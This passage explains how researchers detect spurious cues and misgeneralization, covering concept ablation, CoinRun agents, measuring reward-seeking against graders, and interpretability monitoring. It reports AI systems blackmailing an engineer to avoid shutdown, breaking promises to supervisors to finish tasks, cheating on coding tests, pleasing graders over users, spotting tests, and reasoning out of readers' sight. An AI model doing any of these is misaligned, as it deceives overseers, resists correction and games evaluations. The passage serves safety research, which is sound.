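The agar under the sugar beet discs was fairly easy to catch once someone looked. It was visible in the picture, a plant physiologist could say it was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, and the researchers could make pictures in which it was no longer correlated with the label. The palms around Gorongosa's porcupines were also visible and easy to separate from the animal, but they may have been a legitimate clue.

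A model *misgeneralizes* when it behaves competently on new inputs but follows a different rule from the one its developers intended. Language models and programs that play simple games can misgeneralize too, and there is often no visible cue, no obvious expert to consult and no easy way to collect the right test data.

### Repairing a classifier without new data

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately used no data that would separate the cue from the label. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. There were no exceptions like the ten bobcats at camera A in the invented camera-trap project, so breaking down the errors on similar biographies would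 have revealed nothing.

The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues split this activity into concepts with sparse autoencoders, then estimated how much each concept contributed to the correct answers. The exact method is to switch a concept off, run the model again and measure the change in the loss. That is too slow for a very large number of concepts, so they approximated it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

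change in loss ≈ −g × a

Here a is the concept's activity, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity. If a is 3 and g is −0.2, switching the concept off raises the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier relied on it. For greater accuracy, Marks and colleagues used gradients from ten points between the concept's normal activity and zero.

This left 67 concepts with a sizeable effect. For each, the researchers read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most strongly and looked at which words changed most in probability when the concept was removed. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They switched off all 55, a procedure they call SHIFT. In a second version, they also retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

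The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracies for profession and gender.

| Classifier | All four groups | Male professors and female nurses | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 concepts switched off | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
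| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The repaired and retrained classifier did as well overall as one trained on balanced data. But the original collection contained only male professors and female nurses. A test on a random split of it would have shown accuracy dropping from about 99% to 95% after the repair, and a developer who relied on that test would have kept the faulty version.

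Switching off the concepts the researchers had picked by reading also gave higher accuracy on the worst-scoring group than a selection based on gender labels. When they instead switched off the 55 concepts that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced biographies, overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the selection made by reading.

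They could not do the same with individual neurons, because almost none had a recognizable meaning. This may be partly due to the tools available in 2024. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that people can describe neurons concisely, though the neurons in their study were of a newer type.

The SHIFT repair needed no new labelled data, but Marks and colleagues still needed the balanced biographies to show that it had worked. They had also chosen gender as the cue themselves. Anyone reading the 67 concepts would probably recognize gender and know that it should not decide a person's profession. A team that did not know which cue to look for might have found the list much harder to sort.

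A cue can also be missing from the list. The autoencoders did not reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and this remainder can affect the answer even though it has no description for anyone to judge. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later drew the same kind of diagram for a biography classifier, using both a general autoencoder and a fine-tuned one, and also had to allow for an unexplained remainder.

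### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a cue that has no location in an image. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

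When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill, but it was following the rule "go right". It picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

A heat map cannot highlight "right", because a direction is not a region of the picture. Langosco and colleagues made heat maps for the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, and these highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Across 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's prediction, so any heat on the coin overstated its importance. The wall affected the critic's prediction but not the actor, the part of the network that chooses the moves. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall,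 it kept going right in all 114 cases. Someone who saw only the maps might have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

Once the researchers knew what to vary, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that generalized correctly after further training on the changed levels, with no reward information from them. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

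Another maze experiment lacked the second advantage, a person who can say which feature is irrelevant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape are both visible, and both predicted the reward perfectly in training. Neither is spurious until the developers decide whether the agent should seek yellow things or lines, and they may not notice that they have to decide.

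### Competent or merely confused

The PlantVillage classifiers that were right on 31% of outside images might have been applying a shortcut consistently or failing erratically on unfamiliar pictures. Langosco and colleagues note that this distinction is hard to draw for ordinary classifiers. They were able to make it precise for agents, because an agent produces a series of moves that can be examined.

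They compared how probable an agent's path was under two explanations, that the agent was trying to reach some goal or that it was following fixed responses without one. They tested this in a small grid where each possible goal was one of the grid's squares. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour when the grid changed | Seeking a goal | No goal |
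|---|---|---|
| Went to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Got stuck after starting elsewhere | 72 | 69 |

The difference of about 16 in the first row means goal-seeking is millions of times more probable than the alternative, while the second row slightly favours the explanation without a goal. Langosco and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large, complex environments. It also requires a list of possible goals, which is easy to write when the goals are squares on a grid but hard for a language model.

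### Separating the developer from the grader

Developers train language models partly by having an automated *grader* score their answers. A model can learn to do what the developers want, or it can learn to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model give the same answers. Marks and colleagues had mentioned a very similar problem, that approval and good behaviour can predict the reward equally well, as a reason to develop methods like SHIFT.

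A new-site test works by breaking the link between the cue and the label. Højmark and colleagues broke the link between the grader and the developers by changing what the model had learned about each of them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned, for example, that graders reward one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers measured how often each used a given style. If R₁ is that rate when the grader prefers the style and R₂ is the rate when the users prefer it, the measure is

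gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model tends to agree with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to changes when a style is already very common or very rare.

The opposite preferences are essential because when the researchers described only one party's preference at a time in early trials, a change in behaviour didn't show whom the model was trying to please. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and adopted it because it reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law.

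To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Because the right answer was known in advance, this served the same purpose as planting a hospital tag in X-rays. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

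They then examined four stages of a training run, without safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other parties. Its choices between those other parties changed much less, so the trend does not seem to reflect a general change in how it responded to the documents.

The most worrying result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants finished tasks. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

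| Stage of training | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks. Perhaps it already expected graders to reward finished work. The 9% shows that it could keep the promise, and that whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

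The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a result near zero on a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents had little effect. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Masking tests have a similar problem, because blacking out a leaf removes information but also gives the model an unfamiliar image.

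The method also compares only the parties that the researchers thought to include. They acknowledge that something they did not test, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does. The method is therefore much better at measuring a cue that researchers already suspect than at finding new ones.

The same kind of training can also plant a hidden tendency for others to find. According to Højmark and colleagues, Samuel Marks and other researchers did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using invented documents to teach a model what reward models, a common type of grader, supposedly prefer. The model then generalized and acted on those supposed preferences.

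### When the test becomes training data

A developer who finds a failure can add similar cases to the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects later test results. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes taken drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the assistant behaved well.

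About 10,000 such examples lowered the rate of bad behaviour on the original dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without making the model much safer in general.

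The sugar beet team likewise could not rely on its cleaner heat maps and needed a masking test. For a language model, the separate audit serves the same purpose as the masking test, as long as nobody also trains the model on the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with examples quite unlike the test. In these, a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave careful advice. This set was 28 times smaller than the large set of dilemmas, yet it lowered the rate of bad behaviour on the original test just as much and produced the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%.

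Kutasov and colleagues also found that the AI's name could be a cue, which few people would have thought to list. In one dilemma about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. The name has an exact location in the text, and swapping it is as simple as replacing an image's background. The researchers suggest that under another name the model falls back on how AI systems behave in fiction. In support of this, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced bad behaviour, even though the stories did not involve blackmail or similar traps.

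### Reading concepts inside a language model

The closest counterpart to concept localization is searching a language model's internal activity for a concept such as "grader". Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal activity related to graders, and when they altered it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

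The second example is stronger evidence because it shows that the concept contributed to the behaviour. The first shows only that the concept was present, and the deepfake detector's presence maps showed how misleading that can be. In both cases, the researchers were already looking for awareness of graders, just as someone had to supply examples of a hospital tag before TCAV could find one.

The *Jacobian lens* does not need a concept chosen in advance. It uses gradients averaged over many positions in a text to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Grad-CAM's averaging has a similar weakness. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved lens sorts the model's activity into groups, averages each group separately and mostly discards the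 groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey writes that the decline of visible reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly to explain networks completely, now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity and investigating the causes of bad behaviour.

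Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

### How far the image cases carry over

The table compares the sugar beet case with the newer ones on the three points that made the agar easy to catch.

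| Cue | Does it have a location? | Could someone call it irrelevant in advance? | How did researchers separate it from the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agar around a leaf disc | Yes | Yes | Replaced the background |
| Gender in a biography | Partly, in words such as "she" | Yes | Tested on male nurses and female professors |
| Heading right in CoinRun | No | Yes, if they thought of it | Moved the coin |
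| Colour of a diagonal line | Yes | No | Offered a yellow gem and a red line |
| What a grader rewards | No | Not in general | Taught the model opposite preferences |

The lack of a location was the easiest difficulty to overcome. Moving the coin and changing what a model had learned about its grader each revealed a rule that no heat map could have highlighted. These experiments follow the same logic as a new-site test. Like a random split, testing on more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, or on more biographies of male professors and female nurses, would only have confirmed the high score.

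It is harder for a person to judge which concepts are irrelevant in a programming assistant than in an image classifier. Finding agar in the explanation of a leaf diagnosis is enough to signal a problem. But tests are often relevant to a programming assistant's task, because its user wants code that passes them. The concept "grader" is harmful only when it leads the model to do something the user or developer would not want. Recognizing this requires knowing what they would want in that situation, which a list of active concepts does not show.

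Unlike a camera-trap classifier, a language model can respond to being tested. Højmark and colleagues taught preferences through documents partly because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognized such a test and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred. A developer who wants to know how a reward-seeking model behaves without a grader therefore has to observe it without giving it reason to think it is being graded.
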